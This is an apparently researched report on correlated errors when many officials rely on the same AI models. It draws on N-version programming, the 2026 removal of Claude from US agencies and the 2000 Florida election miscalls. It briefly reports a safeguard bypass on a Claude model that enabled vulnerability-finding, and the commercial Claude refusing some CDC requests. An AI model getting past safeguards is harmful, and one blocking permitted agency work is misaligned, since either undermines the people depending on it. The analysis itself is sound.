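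The study then looked for signs that the models' bias had spread to people. It compared the Metaculus community's forecasts before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, on 179 questions that were open at both times. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. Once the analysis allowed for this, the models' remaining influence was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

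That is weak evidence of safety, because the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus also attracts practised forecasters, who were more accurate than these three models and had little reason to copy them. People who know less about a subject may defer more to AI models.

Before ChatGPT was released, the community's errors across five topics already correlated with the models' errors at 0.87. Afterwards the correlation disappeared. Five topics are too few for a firm conclusion, but the earlier correlation is consistent with models having learned their biases from what people had written. If so, a model would be a poor check on a popular misconception even if nobody had ever copied an AI answer.

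### Why separate developers make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run together, and the system uses the majority output. The method assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions written independently from one specification. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle.

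*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the software versions were individually very reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input far more often than if their failures had been independent. The programmers worked at two universities, so the overlap did not come from colleagues copying each other. Some inputs are harder to handle, and competent people tend to make mistakes on them. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in working environment would do little to reduce shared failures.

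Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and its authors published a reply. The experiment shows that separate authorship cannot guarantee independence, but it covered only one program, so it does not show how large the overlap will be elsewhere. The finding matters again because AI has made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions of a program with language models.

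AI developers have more in common than those programmers did, because they train on much of the same text and often use similar methods. Systems that share components, such as training data, tend to fail on the same cases, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically when developers can reduce such failures without new data. If a model gets a case wrong only because of chance during training, retraining it with different random choices may correct the error. Retraining cannot help if the data lacks the necessary information.

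Suppose a minority makes up one person in 1,000, and several developers share a dataset of 1,000 people. The dataset has a 37 per cent chance of containing nobody from the minority, in which case every model trained on it could fail the same people. Tripling the dataset cuts that chance to 5 per cent. Language models train on far more text, but that text may still include very little about a local party or a small language community.

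Shared mistakes also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Part of that increase is reasonable, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other firms to turn to. A citizen with an unusual argument could likewise have few other ministries to turn to if every ministry's software misread it.

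### What could make models differ more

Choosing models from different families, meaning groups that share a developer and design, is an obvious step but may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula for how often two models both accept a false statement:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

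Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts. If both shares are 20 per cent and r is 0.36, both models accept about 10 per cent of false statements. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to about 8 per cent, while halving p₁ and p₂ instead reduces it to about 4 per cent. In tests of 15 open-weight models, combining models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. Under a second way of reading the models' internal activity, they rose slightly.

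A buyer needs models that are accurate and that tend to make different mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a mixed panel with an average accuracy of 72 per cent answers a question correctly, while a panel averaging 81 per cent gets it wrong because nearly all its GPT models share an error.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, may have found a way to identify such models. They used a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. Two answers with a similar structure shrink more when compressed together than two dissimilar ones. The researchers compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts this way, then checked which pairs of models shared wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Pairs whose answers to the prompts were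 less similar in structure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on the tests.

Panels of five models chosen for dissimilar structure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable panels. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning, while keeping structure constant, did not reduce shared errors. The improvement is modest, but the method needs no answer key, so a ministry could compare models on its own kind of material before buying.

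Varying the input can also help, even with one model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a model to identify who was speaking in recordings of city council meetings. It ran the model with three different sets of examples and context, and the runs were right 84.7, 85.2 and 86.7 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the three was right 87.7 per cent of the time, one percentage point better than the best run. If the runs' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, so most of the potential gain was lost.

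Adding a person to a group of models may help more than adding another model. Suppose five models have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and an equally accurate person has a correlation of 0.2 with each of them. Adding the person raises the effective number from about 1.5 to 1.8, while adding a sixth model would leave it at about 1.5. The 0.2 is an assumption, and it would be far too low for someone who had read the models' answers first. This is another reason for the blind checks suggested earlier for consultations.

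### What disagreement can still detect

Comparing models is still useful for finding doubtful answers. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9 per cent of those answers were right. On the other 681, where at least one model disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1 per cent of the time. People would have had to check all 681 to see about 90 per cent of the majority's mistakes. They would still have missed the 29 items that all nine models got wrong, though nine independent models would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

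A panel can be reliable even when its members disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61 per cent of cases, although the majority is almost certain to be right. The size of the majority matters more than whether anyone dissents. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 94 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent of the time when the vote is 8–6.

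If a panel of AI models splits less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would, and easy questions don't explain it, the models probably share errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit". Corsi and colleagues found a similar warning sign in their marking study, where the models agreed with each other most at the university where they agreed least with human markers.

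Asking models each question in two opposite forms can catch some shared errors without an answer key. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one statement is that 61 is smaller than 72, and its opposite is that 61 is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake, and a checker can see this without knowing any arithmetic. An official could run the same test with the claims that a bill raises fuel tax and that it does not. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in written answers. The method misses errors when models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other.

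Comparing answers from different models works best for catching a fault that only one company introduces. When someone changed Grok's instructions in May 2025, the change did not affect ChatGPT or Claude. Anyone who regularly asked all three the same questions would have seen Grok's answers diverge, even if the models ordinarily made similar mistakes.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Jury theorems assume that one option is objectively correct, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems*. Many questions in AI political analysis have a correct answer, such as when registration closes or whether a senator voted for a bill. Evidence from exams should apply fairly well to these questions, but the models in the Colombian test could not search the web, whereas chatbots that answer voters often do. A search can fill gaps in what a model learned, but it can also lead several models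 to the same unreliable page.

Sorting consultation replies is less clear-cut because people often disagree about whether a reply supports a theme. They also often disagree about Kohli's similar task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, about half of the confusions on items that all nine models got wrong came from seeing contradictions where most people did not. If models treated public comments the same way, several could make the same mistake of reading qualified support for a plan as opposition.

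Other questions, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote, have no agreed correct answer, so nobody can calculate an error rate or a correlation between errors. Models may still give similar answers because they learned from similar text. If five models favour the same policy, their agreement is poor evidence that the policy is right and no evidence that the public wants it. A majority of citizens has authority partly because each citizen is entitled to an equal say, whether or not they choose well, and models have no such entitlement.

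Researchers can sometimes build a correct answer into a political test, as the Dutch data protection authority did with its simulated voters. A similar test would work for summaries of public opinion, where the most serious shared error may be an omission that none of the tests above would detect. An agency could add a few rare arguments to a copy of a consultation, have five models summarise it separately, and record which arguments each one left out. If each model independently omitted 30 per cent of them, all five would omit a given argument about once in 400 cases. If this happened much more often, asking several models would do little to protect people with unusual views from being left out.

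## The removal of Claude from US federal agencies in 2026

Asking several models does little to correct errors they share, but a second supplier can keep work going when the first becomes unavailable. On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Many civilian offices lost access to Claude within days because of a dispute over military uses that had little to do with their work.

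### The dispute over military uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

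The department said that it needed Claude for every lawful purpose and that no supplier should hold a veto over military operations. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, but said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

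On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would either exclude the company as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused despite both threats, the second of which implied that the military needed Claude.

Trump's order required every agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War" to phase it out. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, interpreted the six months as applying to the Pentagon, while FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* interpreted them as applying to any agency already using the technology.

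About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The law he later cited defines this as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and governments usually apply the label to foreign adversaries. He also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Trade associations complained that their members had no clear guidance. The Justice Department later said contractors could still use Claude for non-military work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

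### What civilian agencies used and lost

Civilian agencies mostly used Claude for office work. Staff at the Department of Commerce used it to produce analytical reports, charts and documentation, and the Idaho National Laboratory was testing it for coding. Customs and Border Protection had several AI suppliers for summarising documents, including Anthropic. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025, FedScoop reported. None of these uses involved analysing public comments, but summaries and analytical reports can also shape decisions.

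Although the order mentioned a phase-out, most of these agencies acted at once. The district court recorded these responses:

| Agency | Response |
|---|---|
| General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the government | Suspended Claude on its shared AI platform on 27 February |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access on 27 February |
| HHS | Announced on 27 February that it would disable Claude |
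| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude on 28 February |
| Treasury | Announced the removal on 2 March and completed it that week |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access on 3 March "until further guidance" |
| Commerce | Removed Claude from several offices in early March |

The Department of Veterans Affairs came closest to waiting for guidance, but it cut off access while it waited. The court found no final decision by that department, HHS, Commerce, NASA or the Securities and Exchange Commission to stop using Anthropic. Some other agencies named in the lawsuit took no relevant action.

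Agencies that already had another AI product could switch quickly. HHS told reporters that its staff still had ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive*. The State Department moved its chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model, as PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* reports. Switching may be only a small inconvenience for someone who wants help with a memo, but a team that has tested a model on its own documents has to test the replacement too.

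### Documented and predicted disruption

The clearest recorded interruption came when the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, told teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's models. One contractor also replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. An agency's AI supplier can therefore change even when the agency has no contract with the AI company.

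Trade associations told the court that members had lost contracts and that the order had thrown "workflows into disarray". This is evidence of real trouble, but it comes from companies that wanted the court to block the order, and it concerns contractors more than civil servants. Anthropic expected that, if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 revenue overall. A court suspended the measures before these predictions could be tested.

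The cost of replacing Claude is harder to establish. Anthropic charged each agency $1 for a year under a government-wide deal, so the licence price is almost no guide to what a substitute would cost. Most of the expense would be staff time spent moving files, rewriting instructions and checking the new model's output. The court's account of how agencies responded includes no figures for this and no reports of missed deadlines or backlogs.

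In court, the government described the removals as "internal IT housekeeping" and a choice among optional models. If so, the agencies used Claude but did not depend on it. HHS had offered it to all staff for less than three months, too short a time for most people to forget how to work without it. However, the government was defending its own conduct, and agencies following a presidential order had little reason to publicize lost work. The speed of the removals shows that agencies could comply with the order, but not how much their analysis suffered.

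### The court rulings and the position in November 2026

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations. According to *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (Mayrell, 2026), GSA then restored Claude to its platform and purchasing schedule, and the government reported on 6 April that agencies had restored access. Agencies that had complied on the first day had therefore been without Claude for about five weeks.

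The federal appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was then excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. The injunction did not require anyone to buy Claude, and agencies could still change supplier by ordinary lawful means.

In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. A month later, the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the second designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to prevent some national security uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic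 PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. For now, civilian agencies may use Claude and the Pentagon may exclude it.

### Two fears of dependence

The government feared that a company could restrict or change a tool officials had come to rely on. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Two of the three appeals judges seemed sympathetic to the government at the May hearing. They suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could together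 justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The department first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or stop a model once it is running on the department's systems. The department then argued that a future version could have harmful changes built in. Lin replied that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

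The department's later argument has some merit, because testers can easily miss a narrow change, as the arithmetic on Grok's instructions showed. But the argument applies to every supplier, so it supports strict testing and fixed versions more than it supports removing one company. A buyer may still prefer a supplier it trusts, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

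Civilian agencies may be more exposed to a supplier's restrictions than the military was. The version of Claude built for national security users has no safeguard that can intervene during use, but the ordinary commercial version does. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and nobody in the record suggested malice, but the agency had to ask a company to change a setting before it could do part of its work.

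Critics feared the opposite, that a government could remove a supplier because of its views. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the penalties would discourage companies from speaking frankly about how agencies should use their technology. Contractors told the court they feared similar treatment. AI political analysis could also suffer, because a company that fears losing all its federal business may hesitate to sell officials a model that gives them unwelcome answers. Nothing in the case shows that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect.

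These fears call for different protections. Limits on what suppliers can forbid would reassure the government but not critics, while stronger legal protection for suppliers would reassure only the critics. Being able to change models easily helps an agency leave an unreasonable supplier, but it also makes it easier for a government to punish a reasonable one.

### The June withdrawal and shared infrastructure

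Agencies had little warning before they lost Claude in February, but they knew the reason. A more sudden loss came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said the ban forced it to withdraw both models from all users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities.

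Fable 5 returned to general use after 18 days, while Mythos 5 returned only to a group of American organisations approved by the government. The models were a few days old when they became unavailable, so few people had probably built much around them. Losing a model that had been in use for a year would stop far more work. The order was also aimed at foreigners, so it is especially relevant to ministries outside the United States that use American models.

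An agency that keeps a second AI supplier for such an emergency should check which outside services both suppliers depend on. AI companies rent computers from cloud providers and often use other firms to route and protect their internet traffic. Amazon, for example, is Anthropic's main cloud provider. If an agency reaches two companies' models through the same cloud service, a fault there can cut off both.

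If two suppliers are each unavailable 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's downtime instead comes from a network company that serves both, that rises to about 44 hours. Each supplier's reliability record would look the same in either case, so a buyer has to ask which services the suppliers depend on.

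### What the safeguards would have prevented

Safeguards could have reduced the effects of the president's order, but no technical arrangement would have stopped it. Some safeguards would have worked better in June than in February.

A second contract was the most useful protection in February, because HHS staff could use other products on the day they lost Claude. A second contract helps only while the order covers one company. According to Mayrell, GSA has proposed a standard clause requiring AI suppliers to permit all lawful uses. If several companies refused the clause, agencies could lose them all for the same reason.

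With an interchangeable interface, an agency's software sends requests in a format that many models accept, so engineers can change the model without rebuilding the program. They still have to check whether the new model does the job, as the British transport department's developers do each time they change the model in their consultation tool. Suppose an agency uses Claude for 40 separate tasks, and testing a replacement takes one person three days per task. A team of four would need 30 working days, or six weeks. An interchangeable interface would not shorten that testing, but a six-month phase-out would leave ample time for it.

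If Claude has sorted the first 20,000 comments in a consultation and another model sorts the rest, a difference between the two sets may come from the models instead of the public. The agency should run all the comments through the new model, or at least have both models sort the same sample. To do either, it needs its original material and its approved list of themes in a form another system can read.

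An exit plan would list the tasks that use the model, name a tested replacement for each and specify who keeps the records. HHS preserved its users' history, but it did not tell employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" until 2 March, after it had announced that it would disable Claude. An agency that had already done so could have moved its most urgent work first. Its contract could also require the supplier to help with the move, as Anthropic had offered to do for the Pentagon. Agencies would also need to rehearse a sudden loss of access, because a plan that assumes months of notice is of little use when access ends the same afternoon.

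Running an open-weight model on the agency's own machines gives the best protection against disruption by a supplier. The developer cannot withdraw a copy that the agency already holds, and the model keeps working if an outside cloud service fails. A withdrawal like the one in June would not have affected such a model. In February it could have replaced Claude if the agency had already tested it and had enough computers and staff to run it for everyone.

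Having its own copy of an open-weight model protects an agency much less against its own government than against the model's developer. The Pentagon's copies of Claude were already beyond Anthropic's reach, and Hegseth still ordered their removal. A president could likewise ban an open-weight model. An agency's copy also falls out of date unless staff replace it. This matters less for sorting comments, where the model works from text it receives, than for answering questions about current events.

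Human readers are slower, but no supplier can withdraw them. In the earlier example, the ministry that kept 20 analysts could have read all its replies by hand in the 25 working days that Claude was unavailable, a period of five weeks.

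## How American broadcasters relied on one source for election results

Federal agencies knew at once when they lost Claude, but the source that American television networks shared on election night in November 2000 kept working while giving them all misleading information. The networks announced that Al Gore had won Florida, then retracted it. Early the next morning they announced that George W. Bush had won the state, and with it the presidency, then retracted that too.

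### Why the networks pooled their data

Official counts in American elections take days or weeks, so news organisations gather results themselves and announce, or "call", a winner once they are confident. ABC, CBS and NBC began collecting vote counts jointly in 1964. They later ran separate exit polls, which ask people how they voted as they leave the polling place. In 1990 the networks pooled these as well. *How They Blew It* (Shepard, 2001) reports that this saved each network an estimated $9 million over four years. The two pools merged in 1993 to form Voter News Service (VNS), a consortium of ABC, CBS, CNN, NBC and the Associated Press (AP). Fox joined later.

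Konner, a journalism professor who served on the panel CNN appointed to investigate its coverage, accepts in *The Case for Caution* that pooling paid for larger polls and better models than a single network could afford. But Konner argues that it also left the networks without a second set of data to correct mistakes. Philip Meyer, a pioneer of statistical journalism, had warned of this in 1991. The networks' competing polls had produced different results in 1988, which embarrassed the networks. Meyer thought the visible conflict was useful because it reminded everyone how delicate polls were.

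### From the polling place to the television screen

In Florida, VNS interviewers questioned 4,356 voters in 45 precincts, or voting districts. Other staff phoned in the actual votes from 120 sample precincts, and a third group reported running totals from all 67 counties. Computer models compared these figures with results from a past election in the same places to estimate the statewide result.

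Every VNS member saw the same estimates at the same time. VNS made its own calls, but the networks also had "decision desks" (CBS and CNN shared one), whose analysts could call a state earlier or later than VNS, or not at all.

At 7:50 p.m. the VNS screen for Florida displayed the advice "Call", with an estimated Gore lead of 5.4 percentage points and a "critical value" of 3.2, Shepard reports. The critical value is in effect the lead divided by its standard error (the typical error from using a sample), so the standard error was about 1.7 points. A call required a critical value of at least 2.6, which should produce about one wrong call in 200.

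That calculation left out errors that push a whole sample in one direction. Christopher Achen, a political scientist advising ABC, thought Gore's chance of winning was about 85 per cent, while the model's estimate was above 99. Achen's figure implies a standard error of about five points, three times the one on the screen. The Research Triangle Institute, which VNS hired to review its methods, later agreed that the screens could understate the uncertainty.

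### Florida, 7–8 November 2000

Shepard and the record of a congressional hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001), give most of these times, all Eastern:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00 p.m. | Most Florida polls close, but those in the western Panhandle stay open until 8:00 |
| 7:49–7:55 p.m. | NBC, CBS, VNS, Fox, AP and CNN call Florida for Gore |
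| 8:02 p.m. | ABC television does the same |
| 9:07 p.m. | A typing error adds almost 39,000 votes to Gore's total in Duval County |
| 9:54–10:16 p.m. | CBS, then ABC, AP and VNS, withdraw the call; NBC is the last network to do so |
| About 2:15–2:20 a.m. | Fox and then the other networks call Florida for Bush, but VNS and AP do not |
| 3:11 a.m. | AP tells editors that only 6,000 votes separate the candidates |
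| About 4:00 a.m. | The networks withdraw the call for Bush |

Bush won Florida by 537 votes, after five weeks of recounts and court cases.

### Faulty data and haste

The call for Gore came mainly from faulty data. The exit poll overstated Gore's support, and in Tampa it was off by 16 per cent. Actual votes should have exposed this, but the first few precincts to report were unusual and made it look as if the poll had understated Gore's lead. The model compared the vote with the 1998 election for governor, although the 1996 presidential race would have been a better guide. VNS also underestimated the number of absentee votes, which favoured Bush. VNS's director told the committee that none of these errors alone would have caused the wrong call.

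Haste also contributed. Achen and two other ABC analysts advised waiting, but rival channels had already called Florida for Gore, and ABC followed. The analysts admitted that they could have argued more forcefully.

The error in Duval County came more than an hour after the call, so it didn't cause the call, but AP said it might have withdrawn the call sooner without the error. Shepard blames a VNS operator for the mistake, while AP blamed county officials. Kenneth Goldstein, another of the ABC analysts, noticed it because the same batch of results showed the Republican Senate candidate gaining ground while Gore surged. Comparing two figures from one source can therefore catch some errors without a second source.

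The call for Bush depended on a simpler calculation. If a candidate trails by L votes and R votes remain, the share of the remaining votes that candidate needs in order to draw level, ignoring minor candidates, is

(R + L) / 2R

At about 2:10 a.m., VNS estimated that 180,000 votes remained and that Bush led by about 50,000. Gore would have needed 64 per cent of the remaining votes, which looked out of reach. But about 360,000 votes remained, and a faulty storage device in Volusia County had inflated Bush's lead by 20,000. With the correct figures, Gore needed only 54 per cent. Either error alone would have raised that to 57 or 58 per cent. Many of the uncounted votes were in heavily Democratic areas.

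The data were wrong again, but the networks were more to blame this time because VNS itself did not call the race. CNN's panel found that the networks could have checked two other sources, AP's separate vote count and the state's official returns. In AP's count, Bush's lead fell from over 100,000 votes at 1 a.m. to about 45,000 shortly after 2 a.m., and then to less than 16,000 within 15 minutes.

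AP's count also included the Volusia error until after the networks had made their call, so it was not completely independent. AP avoided the networks' mistake partly because its journalists in Miami and Washington knew where the uncounted votes were. Earlier that evening, AP had used VNS's exit polls and models and, like the networks, wrongly called Florida for Gore. On the second call, it relied on its own count and staff and correctly waited.

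On election night, ABC believed that AP's count was feeding into VNS's models as a check. That link had been planned, but nobody had set it up. An organisation that keeps a second source needs to confirm that it is connected and have someone look at it before making a decision.

### Why agreement was not confirmation

The networks' analysts had little evidence that night about how Florida had voted beyond what VNS gave them. They could add only their judgement of whether that evidence was strong enough, and CBS and CNN did not make separate judgements. Viewers who changed channels saw different presenters and experts reach the same conclusion several minutes apart, so it was natural to think that each network had confirmed the others' work.

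The desks also watched each other. ABC had let its analysts see rivals' calls because it thought the information might help. The networks called the election for Bush within minutes of each other after Fox did so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Blame TV Networks for Election 'Debacle'*. CNN's political director gave the order in its control room a minute after MSNBC's announcement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV News Badly Embarrassed by Bad Calls*. Each new announcement made the result look more certain, although it might have been partly a response to the previous one. As with the citizens who copied one adviser, the number of networks that agreed was a poor guide to the chance of error.

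AP was the only major news organisation that refused to call the race, and its refusal was much better evidence because it had its own figures. But newspaper editors around the country assumed the problem was AP's, and phoned its offices to ask why it was late.

VNS's record encouraged this confidence. In nearly 900 contests since 1990, it and its predecessor had made only one other wrong call, in a 1996 Senate race in New Hampshire. But most of those contests were probably not close, and accuracy in easy races is weak evidence of accuracy in nearly tied ones, where viewers most need a reliable call.

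### The 2002 failure and the later separation

By the February 2001 hearing, the networks had promised not to call a state until all its polls had closed. CNN said it would pay for a second set of sample precincts in the closest states and make no call when the margin was under 1 per cent. ABC promised to shield its analysts from competitive pressure. VNS's members also paid to modernise it.

The rebuilt system failed in its first national test. On election night in November 2002, VNS could not process its exit polls reliably and withheld the results. News organisations could still report the vote count, but they lacked their usual evidence about which groups had supported each party and why. This was less harmful than the failure in 2000, because VNS knew its figures were unreliable and said so. The members closed VNS in January 2003.

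The same six organisations then formed the National Election Pool, which hired Edison Research and the pollster Warren Mitofsky to run exit polls, while AP counted the votes. The members still shared one survey, and in 2004 its early results were again misleading, putting John Kerry ahead in Florida and Ohio. According to Smolkin in the American Journalism Review, the figures leaked to websites, but this time the networks did not report them.

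AP and Fox left the pool after the 2016 election. From 2018 they used AP VoteCast, a survey designed to reach people wherever and however they voted. NORC, the University of Chicago's research organisation, conducted it. ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC stayed with Edison, which also supplied their vote count. For several elections, each group therefore had its own large voter survey and national vote count. If one group had made a mistake like the one in Florida, the other would have had separate evidence against it.

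This separation has largely ended. In October 2025 the research firm SSRS (2025), which had bought Edison, announced a single survey that combines the methods of the two earlier ones. ABC, AP, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC use it, and AP supplies its vote count to the other five. According to SSRS, the November 2026 midterms were the first general election in a decade for which these organisations collaborated on one survey.

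Viewers in 2026 were still better protected than in 2000. According to Singh (2026), in *Explainer-How US news organizations will make midterm race calls*, AP planned to use more than 4,000 reporters to gather actual votes, and it calls a race only when it concludes that the trailing candidate cannot catch up. Fox, CBS and other networks make their own calls from AP's count and other data. Decision Desk HQ, a rival company, collects votes separately for clients including NewsNation, The Hill, Newsmax and the social network X.

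Outlets that make the same call still haven't always judged the race separately. MS NOW and The Wall Street Journal rely on AP's calls, and Reuters cites other organisations' calls. Matching vote counts may also come from the same source, since Decision Desk HQ gets about 80 per cent of votes from official election websites. A county's mistake, like the one in Volusia, could reach both AP and Decision Desk HQ. Both have had to withdraw calls, AP in a 2018 congressional race in California and Decision Desk HQ most recently in a 2026 primary in New Jersey.

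### How far the comparison with AI holds

Ministries that use the same AI model and have their own officials review its output are in a similar position to the networks' decision desks. The officials can judge whether a summary seems well supported, but if they never read the original replies, they can't discover what it left out, and their agreement adds little. A second model helps only if it also reads the original replies. If it reads the first model's summary instead, the ministry is relying on a check that doesn't exist, as ABC did.

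The networks had two advantages over these ministries. They knew they shared a source, whereas an official may not know which model a contractor or another department uses. They also received new evidence all night. They could check the projection against each county's results, so they withdrew the call for Gore after about two hours, and the official count eventually settled who had won. A consultation closes before the analysis ends, so if a model omits an objection, no later results will reveal the omission unless officials have people read a sample of the replies.

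Even an error that the count corrects can do lasting damage. Gore telephoned Bush to concede after the networks' second call, then took it back. At the hearing, John Dingell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the networks' call had made Bush look like the winner and Gore like a spoiler during the weeks of recounts.

Election coverage also explains why people voted as they did, which the official count cannot confirm or correct because ballots record only their choices. Journalists have to learn voters' reasons from surveys. If the shared survey in 2026 had overstated how much the cost of living influenced voters, all the main networks could have given the same wrong explanation, and politicians might have acted on it. Only separate research could have revealed the mistake, which makes this the closest parallel to a faulty AI summary of public opinion. Until the 2025 merger, AP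 VoteCast and the Edison exit poll could have checked each other.

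## Voting machines, paper ballots and audits

The networks' wrong calls in Florida in 2000 did not settle the election, because the state still had ballots that people could count by hand. Electronic voting machines that keep no paper record make a hand count impossible. The Netherlands and Germany both used such machines and later stopped. Many American states count votes by machine but check the result against a random sample of paper ballots. Ministries could check AI summaries in a similar way.

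### How the Netherlands and Germany gave up their machines

By 2006 most Dutch voters used electronic machines, mainly made by Nedap. In October that year the campaign group "We do not trust voting computers" showed on television that someone with a few minutes' access to a Nedap machine could swap the chips that held its program and change how it counted votes. The group also picked up radio signals from the machine that could reveal how a person was voting. An official commission then proposed machines that would print a ballot for each voter to check. In May 2008 the government rejected this proposal and went back to paper ballots and red pencils.

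In Germany, about two million people in five states voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 Bundestag election, which chose the lower house of parliament. The machines stored votes only in electronic memory and printed the totals at the end of the day. Polling staff could check that the number of votes matched the number of voters, but not that each vote had gone to the right party. The interior ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. Two voters challenged the election, and on 3 March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled that using the machines was unconstitutional.

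### The German court's reasoning

The court held that elections must be public, a principle it drew from the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law. Every citizen must therefore be able to reliably check the essential steps of voting and counting without expert knowledge, even when officials run the election properly.

The judges were especially concerned about how widely a software failure could spread. Rigging a paper election takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery, but one faulty or altered program can affect every machine that runs it. The same danger arises when many ministries use one AI model, because they share its errors.

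The government relied on seals, official testing and approval of sample machines. The court decided that such measures could not replace a check by citizens. It also decided that publishing test reports or the machines' source code would add little. Only specialists can assess that material, and it concerns a stage long before anyone votes. Having the machine count again does not help, because it rereads the same stored votes.

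By this standard, it is not enough for a company to publish its chatbot's instructions or for a ministry to publish its tool's test scores, because neither lets a citizen check a particular answer or summary. But the ruling applies only to elections, and a looser standard may be reasonable for consultations, which do not choose a government.

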